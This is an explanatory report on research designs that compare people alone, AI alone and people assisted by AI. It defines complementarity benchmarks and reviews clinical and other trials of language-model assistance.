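# Three-arm studies comparing humans alone, AI alone and humans with AI

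## What does an AI-alone arm add to a trial of AI assistance?

Researchers usually test whether an AI system helps people with their work by giving it to some people, withholding it from others, and comparing how the two groups do. Many recent experiments of this kind study large language models, programs such as ChatGPT that learn patterns from text and write replies to users. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 practitioners who run such experiments. Of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews, 15 were trials that compared a group with access to a model to a group without it.

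A three-arm study also measures how well the AI does on the same tasks when nobody changes its answers.

- In the human-alone condition, people do the task without the AI under study, usually with their ordinary tools, such as web search.
- In the assisted condition, people do the task with access to the AI and make the final decision themselves.
- In the AI-alone condition, the AI answers the same tasks, graders score its answers in the same way, and no person changes them.

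Some of the studies that Paskov and colleagues heard about limit people in the humans-alone arm to a basic internet search, while others let them consult human experts or use other software. A gain over humans alone is therefore always a gain over people with a particular set of resources.

Randomization means that chance decides who gets the AI, so that the groups don't differ systematically in skill or enthusiasm before the study begins. An arm is one of the groups in a trial. A vignette is a written case description that stands in for a real patient or client. Blinded scoring means that the graders don't know which condition an answer came from. This is important because participants will almost certainly notice that they are using a chatbot, and their expectations of it may affect how they perform. The practitioners in the RAND interviews considered blinded grading only a partial remedy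 for the effect of these expectations.

### One hundred cases

Comparing assisted people with people working alone shows whether access to the AI helps, which is what most trials test. An AI-alone arm allows two more comparisons. Comparing it with the assisted arm shows whether the person adds anything, and comparing it with the human-alone arm shows whether people or the AI perform better alone.

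In a hypothetical trial of 100 yes-or-no cases, people working alone get 70 right, people with the AI get 78, and the AI alone gets 88.

A two-arm trial would include only people working alone and people using the AI. It would correctly show that access to the AI raised accuracy by 8 points, and the researchers might well recommend the tool. But they would not be able to tell that people using the AI were 10 points less accurate than the AI alone. Assistance reduced errors from 30 to 22, while the AI alone made 12.

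The ranking of the three arms varies between real studies. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design and the same level of AI accuracy for several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying photographs of birds. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) cites a coding benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) with scores for all three conditions. The table shows these results beside those of the invented trial. Figures are percentages of tasks done correctly, except in the last two columns, which give differences in percentage points.

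| Task | People alone | People with AI | AI alone | Assisted minus people alone | Assisted minus AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented trial | 70 | 78 | 88 | +8 | −10 |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55 | 69 | 73 | +14 | −4 |
| Bird photographs | 81 | 90 | 73 | +9 | +17 |
| Coding benchmark | 18.9 | 31.1 | 0.7 | +12.2 | +30.4 |

Someone who saw only the gains over people alone, which run from 8 to 14 points, would think these were four versions of the same result. The last column runs from 10 points below the AI to 30 points above it. (The coding benchmark's designers built it for collaboration, so the AI's near-zero score there is poor evidence about coding in general.)

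Several examples of the first pattern come from medicine. Khosravi and Huo reanalysed two studies in which clinicians judged chest X-rays or possible melanomas with and without AI support. The data covered 8,723 judgments in six settings. On average, assisted clinicians scored higher than unassisted ones but lower than the model in all six settings. However, two of the six gains over unassisted clinicians were too small to distinguish from zero, and some clinicians saw the same case more than once, so seeing it earlier may have influenced their later judgments.

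Comparing people alone with the AI alone is also useful in itself. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes running human-only, AI-only and mixed teams on AI research tasks. If the AI-only teams did best, that would suggest greater potential for automating the research. If the mixed teams did best, people would still be contributing something, but what they contributed would depend on the protocol, for example on whether they only reviewed the AI's output or took over subtasks.

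### What the missing ten cases imply

The AI-alone score also reveals something about how people used the advice. Suppose that people in the invented trial saw the AI's answer to every case, and that these were the same answers the researchers scored in the AI-alone condition. The AI was right on 88 cases and wrong on 12. Let *U* be the number of right answers that people rejected, and *R* the number of wrong answers that they caught and corrected. Then their score is

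88 − *U* + *R* = 78, and so *U* = *R* + 10.

People made 22 errors and the AI made 12, so people must have rejected at least 10 of the AI's correct answers. If they caught 4 of its mistakes, they let the other 8 through and must have rejected 14 correct answers.

People can go wrong with AI advice in two basic ways. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring advice that is right, and over-reliance is accepting advice that is wrong. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, a 2026 experiment, counts these errors by classifying each decision made with advice as right advice accepted, wrong advice rejected, over-reliance or under-reliance.

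Total scores don't show how many decisions belong in each bin. With scores of 78 and 88, people might have accepted all 12 of the AI's mistakes or none of them, and only case-by-case records would show how many. Sorting decisions into bins also requires marking the AI's answers right or wrong, so a study that reports over-reliance already has much of what it needs to calculate an AI-alone score.

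The sum above assumes that people saw the answer the AI gives on its own. But a chatbot's answer depends on what the user types, so the user may never have received the better answer the AI gave alone.

### An arm with nobody in it

What most researchers call the "AI-alone arm" is seldom an arm in the strict sense, because no participants are assigned to it. Researchers run the model on the same cases and send its answers to the same graders. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), for example, Goh, Gallo and colleagues put each vignette to GPT-4 three times alongside their trial with physicians.

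The glossary in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes randomized trials from benchmark evaluations. A randomized trial assigns people to have or not have the AI and estimates how access affects them. A benchmark evaluation scores a model's outputs against a fixed test set, with no human subjects, and a high score does not imply that the model's users will do better. Adding an AI-alone arm to a trial of AI assistance in effect adds a benchmark evaluation.

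*Collaborative and AI-Supported Requirements Elicitation* (2026) reports an experiment on working out what a piece of software should do. It describes the conditions in which a language model wrote the document by itself as baselines "rather than collaborative participant groups". In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), which used a word-guessing game, 210 people played in relay, 179 played by themselves and 114 shared games with an AI. The AI-only condition consisted of 20,000 calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

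The 179 solo players differ from one another and represent a wider population of possible players. The 20,000 calls all go to one model with one prompt, so they measure very precisely how that model behaves under that prompt but provide almost no evidence about any other model. The calls therefore shouldn't be treated as a sample 100 times larger than the others.

Randomization would also do little for the AI. Researchers need it for people because people vary, and because someone who has already solved a case can't come to it fresh in another condition. A model can answer every case, and it carries no memory between sessions unless somebody gives it one. In a three-arm study, randomization therefore supports the comparison between assisted and unassisted people, while the quality of the comparison with the AI depends on how closely the conditions match in cases, information and grading.

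### Why so many studies leave it out

Two-arm studies are still the norm. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found an AI-alone score for only 171 of the 1,955 effects they pooled.

Sometimes the AI can't do the whole task. A language model can suggest what to look for in a sore abdomen but can't press on it. Vaccaro and her co-authors noted that their 2024 review missed tasks that a person and an AI can do together but not separately, because it included only experiments that reported all three scores. Three-arm studies therefore probably lean towards self-contained problems that fit in a prompt. According to the 2026 analysis, experiments with an AI-alone score may also differ systematically from the rest.

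Sometimes the law requires a human decision. In California, only a licensed natural person may practise medicine, and AI may not diagnose or treat patients, according to the Medical Board of California (2026). The California Assembly's analysis of *AB 1979* (2026) describes a bill that prohibits basing a clinical decision solely on a decision-support system's output and requires a licensed professional to exercise independent judgment. The governor has since signed it, as Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports. Utah, by contrast, has let an AI system renew prescriptions, as described in Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI* (2026). Where the law requires a human decision, the choice is between a person with the tool and a person without it.

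Where the law bars an AI from deciding real cases, a trial may still be able to score the AI's answers. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, did this with bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether an arrested person may leave on a signature or must post cash. The judge saw a risk-scoring algorithm's recommendation in randomly chosen hearings, and the algorithm never decided a case by itself.

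When a judge demands cash bail, nobody can observe how that person would have behaved after release on a signature, so nobody knows for certain whether the demand was a mistake. To score the algorithm afterwards, the study therefore calculated the range within which the difference in error rates must lie. The judge did no better with the recommendations than without them. The algorithm alone did worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime, and it tended to demand cash from more people who would have stayed out of trouble. Without the AI-alone comparison, the trial would not have shown that the judge did better than the algorithm on these measures.

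In other studies the question is only whether a tool helps. Seven of the 16 studies in the RAND interviews dealt in some way with misuse, meaning whether a language model could make an attacker more capable. The right comparison there is the same attacker without the model. A hospital that has already ruled out automation can also reasonably run a two-arm trial, comparing staff with and without the tool.

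Cost is a less convincing reason to leave out the AI-alone arm. Recruiting skilled people and having them do the tasks is expensive, but once researchers have paid for that, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* puts the extra cost of an AI-only evaluation at close to nothing. Habit may explain some of the omissions. Vaccaro and her co-authors suspected in 2024 that many researchers and journals assume that people alone are the baseline to beat. Vaccaro told MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that organizations have a further reason to make the comparison, because they tend to overestimate the systems they already have. She recommended randomized experiments across all three set-ups.

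The invented trial raises most of the questions in the rest of this report. Is the assisted score of 78 a success because it beats the 70 that people scored alone, or a failure because it falls short of the AI's 88? Do real trials with doctors and studies of other kinds of work show the same pattern, and what is the average over hundreds of experiments? Did the AI have the same information as the people? How should researchers design and analyse a study that can reliably tell 78 from 88? In the ten lost cases, did the right answer never come up in the conversation, or did experts see it and reject it? When could a person have raised the result above 88, has any way of organising the work achieved this, and is there less room to do so as AI improves? If an AI does better alone on 100 written cases, how far does that justify letting it work alone in practice?

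## What must a human-AI team beat to count as a success?

The assisted score of 78 in the invented trial passes one common test and fails a stricter one. To state both tests, let *H* be the outcome when a person handles a case alone, *A* the outcome when the AI handles it alone, and *T* the team's outcome in the assisted condition. On yes-or-no cases, each outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. E is the average over people and cases.

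- Weak complementarity means that the team beats the person alone: E[*T* − *H*] > 0.
- Strong complementarity means that the team beats both the person alone and the AI alone: E[*T* − *H*] > 0 and E[*T* − *A*] > 0.

The team in the invented trial scored 8 points above the person alone and 10 below the AI alone, so it shows weak complementarity but not strong. The two tests can give different results only when the AI alone does better than people alone. If people do better than the AI, any team that beats them also beats the AI.

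The average of a difference equals the difference of the averages, so researchers can estimate both gains from separate groups of participants, without asking anyone to do the same case with and without the AI.

### The names for these tests

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, use "complementary team performance" for a team that does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) adopted the term in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*. Vaccaro and colleagues, in their 2024 review, call the same result "human-AI synergy" and use "human augmentation" for a gain over humans alone. Later work such as *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) also uses "synergy" in this sense.

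The word "synergy" comes from research on groups of people, where the weaker test has a different benchmark. In *Too close or too far hurts*, Meslec and Curseu say that a group has weak synergy if it outperforms its average member and strong synergy if it outperforms its best member. By this definition, the team in the invented trial would not have even weak synergy, because it scored 78 and the average of the person's and the AI's scores was 79.

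| Term | Who uses it | What the team must beat |
|---|---|---|
| Human augmentation | Vaccaro and colleagues | The person alone |
| Human-AI synergy | Vaccaro and colleagues | Both the person alone and the AI alone |
| Complementary team performance | Bansal and colleagues, Hemmer and colleagues | Both the person alone and the AI alone |
| Weak synergy in human groups | Meslec and Curseu | The average member |
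| Strong synergy in human groups | Meslec and Curseu | The best member |

A preprint of the 2024 review also defines its own "weak synergy", in which a team beats either the person or the AI but not both. A team that beat the AI but did worse than the person would meet this definition, although it would fail the test of weak complementarity.

### Three ways to pick the better one

A team achieves strong complementarity when it beats both the average for humans alone and the average for AI alone. Researchers sometimes use a stricter benchmark, which the same team can fail.

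Suppose the human-alone average of 70 comes from two participants, who score 92 and 48 on the same 100 cases. The AI gets 88 right. Of the 12 cases the AI gets wrong, the first participant gets 10 right and the second gets 4.

| | Person alone | AI alone | Better of the two scores | Cases that at least one gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First participant | 92 | 88 | 92 | 98 |
| Second participant | 48 | 88 | 88 | 92 |
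| Average | 70 | 88 | 90 | 95 |

The better of the two averages is 88, the larger of the first two figures in the bottom row. Choosing the better agent separately for each participant gives 90, and choosing it separately for each case gives 95. The first benchmark is max(E[*H*], E[*A*]), the second is the average over participants of the larger of their own score and the AI's, and the third is E[max(*H*, *A*)]. Each benchmark is never lower than the one before it, because choosing the better agent separately for smaller sets of cases can't lower the score. All three are equal if one agent does at least as well as the other on every case.

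*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains why each participant needs their own benchmark. Imagine two participants who average 70 alone and an AI that scores 88 alone. In the team arm, the first participant ignores the AI and scores 92, while the second copies its every answer and scores 88. The team average is 90, which beats both 70 and 88, so the trial shows strong complementarity. An employer might be happy with the two extra points over the AI, but neither participant beat the higher of their own solo score and the AI's. Baek and colleagues call this a selection effect.

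To measure directly how many people do better with the AI than either they or the AI would alone, researchers would need each person's score on the same task with and without the AI, and they usually see only one of the two. Baek and colleagues prove that the scores of the assisted and unassisted groups still set a minimum on that share. Suppose the AI scores 88, and 60% of people working alone score 88 or less, but only 25% of assisted people do. Then 75% of people would score above 88 with help, and 60% would score 88 or less without it. At least 35% of people must be in both groups, and with help they beat both their own solo score and the AI's. In Baek and colleagues' own experiment on stock ordering, the minimum was between 30% and 60%, depending on the scenario.

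Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argues for comparing the team with the better agent on each case. In one of the paper's small examples, the team has an average error of 1 and the better agent overall has an average error of 2, so the team succeeds if only averages are compared. But on every case one agent or the other had an error of 0, so the team always did worse than an answer it already had.

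A team that always picks either the human's answer or the AI's can't beat a benchmark that takes the better of the two on each case. Even a person who knew exactly when to trust the AI would only tie. To do better, the team needs an answer that neither member started with, which is quite possible with numerical estimates. If a person values a house at $300,000 and an AI values it at $340,000, they can beat both estimates by settling on $320,000, provided that this is close to the real price.

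Ferrario proves that when a human and an AI each give a probability for a yes-or-no event, no rule that stays between the two forecasts can beat the case-by-case benchmark under the usual ways of scoring forecasts. If a doctor puts the chance of a disease at 60% and the AI puts it at 80%, then 70% is a worse forecast than 80% if the patient has the disease, and worse than 60% if not. A team could still beat the benchmark by going beyond both figures, say to 90%, because two separate assessments both suggest disease.

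Ferrario considers the case-by-case benchmark useful in diagnosis, triage and court decisions, where individual errors matter. When the realistic alternative is to use one system for everything, Ferrario considers the better of the two averages sufficient. But the case-by-case benchmark seems too strict a test of success, even in medicine. A hospital can't replace a team with whoever is right about each patient, because nobody knows who that is at the time. The benchmark also counts lucky guesses. If two people answer yes-or-no questions by flipping coins, at least one of them will be right 75% of the time. The benchmark works better as a rough upper limit on how much a team could gain by choosing well between its members' answers.

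### How much of the possible gain does a team achieve?

Hemmer and colleagues define a team's complementarity potential as the amount of error its better member makes alone, which is the most the team could remove. In their example, a person and an AI each decide the same 25 cases. The AI gets 13 wrong, the person gets 15 wrong, and both are wrong on 5. The AI is the better member, so the potential is 13 cases, made up of 8 that the person gets right and 5 that both get wrong.

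- The inherent potential is the 8 cases that the AI gets wrong and the person gets right. The right answer exists before the two interact, and the team only has to choose it.
- The collaborative potential is the 5 cases that both get wrong, where the team needs a new answer. For example, a radiologist might think that a patient has a malignant tumour while the AI finds no cancer. By putting the AI's reading of the scan together with the patient's history, they might correctly conclude that the tumour is benign.

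Hemmer and colleagues then suppose that the team gets 9 cases wrong, a reduction of 4 from the AI's 13 errors, or 31% of the potential. They call this reduction the complementarity effect, and it comes from three groups of cases.

| What happens when they work alone | Cases | Cases the team gets right | Change from the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, person right | 8 | 3 | +3 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 3 | +3 |
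| AI right | 12 | 10 | −2 |
| Total | 25 | 16 | +4 |

The inherent effect is 3. The collaborative effect is 1, because Hemmer and colleagues subtract the 2 cases that the team spoiled from the 3 that it newly solved. The collaborative figure is hard to interpret by itself because it could be low for two reasons that would need quite different remedies: discussion produced no new answers, or people rejected good advice and kept their own wrong answers. Reporting all three rows would avoid the problem.

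For the invented trial, the same calculation gives a potential of 12 and an effect of −10.

### Which test is the right one?

Vaccaro and colleagues accept the gain over people alone as a useful measure where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. But they think most people who talk about the potential of human-AI systems expect the combination to beat both the human alone and the AI alone, because otherwise they would just use the better one.

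Bansal and colleagues similarly argue, in terms of utility, that a rational developer would deploy a team only if it improved decisions. They noticed that earlier studies credited AI explanations with improving people's accuracy, although in each study the AI alone was more accurate than the team. In one, people spotted fake reviews with 51.1% accuracy alone and 74.6% with the AI, while the AI alone reached 87.0%. Their own experiment used an AI about as accurate as the human participants, so that both could contribute.

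This argument is incomplete because Bansal and colleagues were writing about settings where it is too risky, or illegal, for the AI to act alone. A hospital in that position is choosing between 70 with staff alone and 78 with the team, so the team is clearly better. The strong test still shows that staff are getting much less out of the AI than they might, which is a reason to improve the training or the interface, but not to withdraw the tool.

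If the hospital is free to let the AI decide, 78 is a poor result, at least on accuracy. The strong test is also the relevant one for a legislature considering whether to keep a rule that a person must decide, because the legislature can't use that rule as a reason to ignore the AI-alone score.

Accuracy may be the wrong thing to compare, however. An anonymous referee made this objection to an early version of the 2024 review, in comments published in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. The referee expected either the person or the AI to dominate on average performance in most tasks, so that a team would seldom beat both. Rare failures barely change an average score, but the referee argued that worry about them is why people insist on human involvement in high-stakes work, and that even an error rate of 0.1% can cripple a software system.

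Vaccaro and colleagues responded by suggesting measures that weight each error by its severity. Suppose that one of the AI's 12 errors in the invented trial is a disaster 50 times as severe as an ordinary mistake, and that the team makes 22 ordinary mistakes. If an ordinary mistake counts as 1, the AI's errors total 11 + 50 = 61 and the team's total 22, so the team now beats the AI. Strong complementarity can still be used as a test, with severity-weighted errors in place of accuracy.

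The claim that people catch an AI's rare, disastrous errors is plausible, but it remains a hypothesis until there is direct evidence. Small trials can't provide that evidence. If a failure happens once in 1,000 cases, a trial with 100 cases has only about a 10% chance of including one.

### Is strong complementarity a good standard at all?

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that strong complementarity, which they call simply "complementarity", shouldn't be a gold standard by itself.

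One of the critics' objections is that researchers can only establish a team's advantage afterwards, once they know the right answers, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to trust the AI about the patient in the room. The critics acknowledge that this applies to every accuracy score. They also object that nobody knows how well the advantage lasts when developers update the AI or users learn, which matters more for anyone who wants to rely on an old trial.

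They also object that the standard is only relative. If a person gets 50% of yes-or-no questions right, an AI gets 52% and the team gets 55%, the team has strong complementarity but is barely better than chance. A good average can hide worse results for some groups of patients. The standard also leaves out the size of the gain and the resources needed to achieve it, so a team that gains half a point by doubling the time per case passes, and so does a team that halves its errors with no extra resources.

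A good team can also fail this standard. If the AI makes no errors, no team can beat it, so a person who accepts all of its answers will be perfectly reliable but never achieve strong complementarity. Ferrario and colleagues regard this as a degenerate case and note that counting ties as successes would avoid it.

They would keep strong complementarity as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable. On their account, a patient or regulator is justified in accepting a team's answer if the process behind it usually gives adequate results. A record of beating both the human alone and the AI alone is evidence of such a process, since it suggests that either one alone would have been less reliable. Training, monitoring and error rates for different groups are evidence too. They want researchers to aim for "efficient complementarity", where the gain doesn't depend on giving the user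 extra work.

These are good reasons not to treat strong complementarity as proof that a team works well, but they are a weaker defence of a team that does worse than its best member. In the invented trial, keeping a person in charge leads to 10 extra errors in every 100 cases and also takes up the person's time. Anyone who defends the arrangement has to say what benefit it brings. If the benefit is fewer severe errors or fairer results across groups of patients, a three-arm trial can check by measuring these in each arm. If the benefit is that a person is accountable for the decision, the trial can show how many extra errors that involves, but no score can settle whether accountability is worth them.

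## What did trials of doctors using language models find?

In late 2023, Goh and colleagues ran a trial with a result much like the invented one. Physicians scored 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Later trials had quite different results, including one that used the same cases and scoring.

### The 2023 diagnostic trial

Fifty US physicians took part, 26 of them attendings (fully qualified doctors) and 24 residents (doctors still in specialist training). Half could use GPT-4, through ChatGPT Plus, along with their usual reference tools, such as Google or the clinical reference site UpToDate. The other half could use the same reference tools but were told not to use any language model. Everyone had one hour to work through up to six vignettes, and the researchers asked them to prioritize quality over finishing them all.

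The vignettes described real patients, with their histories, examination findings and laboratory results. They came from a set of 105 cases used in a 1994 study of diagnostic software. The cases had never been public, so they should not have been in GPT-4's training data. Four physicians on the research team picked the six vignettes, avoiding very simple cases and extremely rare diseases. They also replaced phrases that would give the answer away. For example, "livedo reticularis" became a purple, red, lacy rash.

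Goh and colleagues scored the reasoning as well as the final answer. In an exercise called structured reflection, participants named three possible diagnoses for each case, listed the findings for and against each one, chose the most likely, and proposed up to three next steps. Two physicians graded each answer blind and met to settle any disagreement of more than 10%. A score of 76% is therefore 76% of the available points, not the percentage of patients diagnosed correctly.

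After adjustment for differences between participants and between cases, the physicians with GPT-4 scored 2 points higher. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −4 to 8. The trial did not show that GPT-4 helped, but it did not rule out a gain of 6 or 7 points. It had enough participants for a good chance of detecting a difference of 8 points, but it could easily have missed a smaller one.

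For the AI-alone condition, the researchers refined one prompt over several iterations and used it for every case, followed by the vignette and its questions. A physician entered the prompts and did not alter the replies. The researchers ran the prompt three times in separate sessions and mixed the answers with the physicians' before grading. After adjustment, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the unassisted physicians (confidence interval 2 to 30).

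That interval is very wide because the AI-alone condition had only 18 answers, three for each of six cases. Goh and colleagues labelled the comparison secondary and exploratory. They report an adjusted difference only between AI alone and the unassisted physicians. The only comparison with the assisted physicians is between medians, which were 92% for AI alone and 76% for the assisted physicians.

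Physicians using GPT-4 scored far below GPT-4 alone. Goh and colleagues suggested that this was because the quality of GPT-4's answers depends heavily on the prompt, and that training in prompting might help. The physicians had received no such training, because hospitals usually provide chatbots without much of it. The trial could not test this explanation because it had no group with training or a ready-made prompt.

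A later analysis offers it little support. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of chat logs that compared physicians who entered the whole case, copied parts of it, summarized it themselves or typed short searches. No approach was associated with higher scores. But the physicians chose their own approach, so those who pasted in the whole case may have differed from the others in ways that hid a benefit.

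Several randomized trials besides the one by Goh and colleagues have tested open-ended diagnostic reasoning, and most of them found that AI assistance improved it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, overlooks these trials, calling the Goh trial the only one and concluding that AI assistance has not improved such reasoning.

### The same cases with a different way of working

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave the same six vignettes, with the same scoring, to 70 other physicians, who used a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The physician and the AI each analysed the case, and the AI then produced a table that compared the two analyses, marked where they disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. One group saw the AI's analysis first. The other group wrote their own answers first, then pasted them into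 the AI with the vignette and revised them.

In a trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first, 82% when they saw it second, and 75% with the usual tools. The AI alone scored 90%, and neither group that saw its analysis differed significantly from it.

According to the preprint *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), the 75% comes from the first answers of the physicians who saw the AI second, since there was no separate unassisted group. Some of their improvement to 82% could therefore come from taking a second look at the case, which might have helped even without an AI.

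The researchers calculated the AI-alone score from a sample of 30 opening replies in the sessions where the AI went first. The AI's median score was 90%, but its mean was 87%. The physicians' scores are means, so the assisted physicians were 2 and 5 points behind the AI, not 5 and 8. The trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points between the two workflows, so the lack of a significant gap doesn't show that the physicians performed as well as the AI.

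The physicians who answered first also got different advice. Their instructions to the AI included their answers, and the AI apparently did not analyse the case independently, although the researchers had told it to. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of a physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the AI had seen them and 3% of the time when it had not. The AI-alone score of 87% therefore doesn't measure the quality of the advice this group received.

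Assisted physicians scored 82% or 85% in the newer trial and 76% in the earlier one, although the scores of unassisted physicians (75% and 74%) and the AI's median scores (89.5% and 92%) were almost the same in both. Everett and colleagues attribute the higher assisted scores to redesigning the AI for collaboration. That may well be right, but physicians were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other, and the trials differed in other ways. About 39% of physicians in the newer trial used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% in the earlier one. Those in the newer trial also watched a demonstration of how to paste in the vignette, so the AI nearly always had the complete case. A trial that gave one group the custom version and another group ordinary ChatGPT, with the same demonstration, could separate the effect of the redesign from these other differences.

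### Deciding what to do for the patient

Management means choosing tests and treatments while weighing risks and the patient's wishes. It often has several right answers, while diagnosis often has one. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, randomly assigned 92 physicians to work on five management vignettes with or without GPT-4. The physicians received each case in stages and could not go back to change earlier answers.

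Physicians with GPT-4 averaged 43.0% and those without it 35.7%, an adjusted gain of 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone, which the researchers ran five times on each case, averaged 43.7%. The assisted physicians were 0.9 points behind it, but the interval runs from 9.0 points behind to 7.2 points ahead. The trial gives good evidence of weak complementarity, but its estimates are too imprecise to establish whether the assisted physicians equalled the AI, or even that the AI was better than the unassisted physicians (it led by 7.3 points, interval −0.7 to 15.4).

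These low scores are less bad than they look, because the rubric gave points for every answer that a panel of experts considered reasonable, and nobody would normally list them all. It also did not deduct points for wrong answers. This scoring rewards writing more, and chatbots write a lot. The published version, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), reports that longer answers did score higher, and that adjusting for length cut the gain from 6.5 points to 3.7. The adjustment may go too far, since a better plan can take more words. However, the assisted plans were not clearly safer. Graders thought that 7.7% of the assisted answers could cause severe harm, against 7.5% of the others.

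Assisted physicians also spent about two minutes longer on each case. Stanford Medicine (2025) calls the reason for their improvement "up for debate", because the chatbot might have supplied ideas that the doctors lacked or simply made them think harder. The gain was still 5.4 points after adjustment for time. As a better test, the researchers suggest asking another group to pause and reconsider without AI.

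### The students who beat the model

Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, found strong complementarity, a rarer result. They randomly assigned 68 German medical students to diagnose three cases of rheumatic disease with or without ChatGPT-4o. Students in the AI group first answered without it, then entered the full case with a standard prompt. Study staff made them repeat this step if they left anything out. The students could ask follow-up questions before giving a final answer.

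The assisted students put the right diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for the unassisted students and 71.6% for the model alone. Roemer and colleagues report no significance test for the 6-point difference between the assisted students and the model (79 versus 73 correct out of 102).

The students' whole lead over the model comes from one case, a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis. The model usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a disease that begins in childhood, and gave only 6 of the 34 students the right diagnosis, but 18 students eventually reached it. On the other two cases, the percentages imply that the model was right in 67 of 68 chats and the students in 61.

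The arthritis case was also the only one where fewer students had the right diagnosis after seeing the AI's suggestion. Of the 34 students, 25 had it before and 18 afterwards. So the students beat the model on that case mainly because many of them kept an answer they already had. Two did so after asking the model about the age limit for the juvenile disease. The study used only three cases, all from public teaching materials that may have been in the model's training data, so it is weak evidence that students and a chatbot generally do better together than the chatbot alone.

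### Harder cases and a newer model

In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) tested AMIE, a Google language model with extra training on medical text, on 302 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published as diagnostic puzzles. Twenty experienced internists each wrote a list of possible diagnoses without help, then revised it using either search engines and reference works or those tools plus AMIE. Specialists who knew the full case judged whether the list contained the final diagnosis.

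The internists' lists of up to ten diagnoses included the right one in 33.6% of cases without help, 44.4% with search and 51.7% with AMIE. AMIE alone listed it in 59.1%, even though the internists saw the images and tables from each case and AMIE had only the main text. The cases were public, but AMIE did nearly as well (55.4%) on the 56 whose text did not overlap with its training data.

McDuff and colleagues interviewed the internists about the gap. Some had stuck to their first list of diagnoses, some had steered AMIE towards wrong conclusions with their follow-up questions, and some would have liked it to tell them when it was unsure. These are reasonable guesses, but the study didn't measure how much each problem contributed.

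*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, a newer model that can reason at length before it answers. The 97 participants, three quarters of them kidney specialists, each evaluated up to ten complex kidney cases. They included the right diagnosis in their top three in 37.2% of cases without AI and 57.5% with it, while GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%.

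This trial casts doubt on prompting as a general explanation for the lost advantage. Participants wrote their own answer and then saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5, so they did not write prompts. In 178 responses, the participant was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. Participants corrected only 85 of these (48%) after seeing its suggestion.

Participants in the AI group scored only 25.4% before they saw the suggestions, well below the 37.2% scored by the group without AI. Perhaps they put less effort into an answer they knew they could revise, or perhaps the groups differed by chance. Comparing the two groups gives a more cautious estimate of the gain (20 points) than comparing the AI group's scores before and after the suggestions (32 points).

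### The trials side by side

The trials use different scales, so their raw scores can't be compared. The last column of the table gives the improvement from assistance as a percentage of the AI's lead over unassisted people. In the trial by Bentegeac and colleagues, for example, the AI scored 39.9 points higher than unassisted people, and assistance raised people's scores by 20.3 points, or 51% of that lead.

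| Trial | Participants | Task and measure | Model | People alone | People with AI | AI alone | Share of the AI's lead gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 50 physicians | 6 general cases, median share of rubric points | GPT-4 | 74 | 76 | 92 | 11% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 27 physicians | Same 6 cases, mean share of rubric points | Custom GPT-4 | 75 | 85 | 87 | 83% |
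| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 43 physicians | Same | Custom GPT-4 | 75 | 82 | 87 | 58% |
| Goh and colleagues, management | 92 physicians | 5 management cases, mean share of rubric points | GPT-4 | 35.7 | 43.0 | 43.7 | 91% |
| Roemer and colleagues | 68 students | 3 rheumatology cases, right diagnosis first | GPT-4o | 32.4 | 77.5 | 71.6 | 115% |
| McDuff and colleagues | 20 internists | 302 published puzzles, right diagnosis in top ten | AMIE | 44.4 | 51.7 | 59.1 | 50% |
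| Bentegeac and colleagues | 97 clinicians | Up to 10 kidney cases, right diagnosis in top three | GPT-5 | 37.2 | 57.5 | 77.1 | 51% |

In every row except the students', the order from worst to best is people alone, people with AI, then AI alone. Khosravi and Huo found the same order for X-rays and melanomas. The shares are rough, especially for the management trial, where the AI's lead was itself uncertain, but a range from 11% to 115% still needs some explanation.

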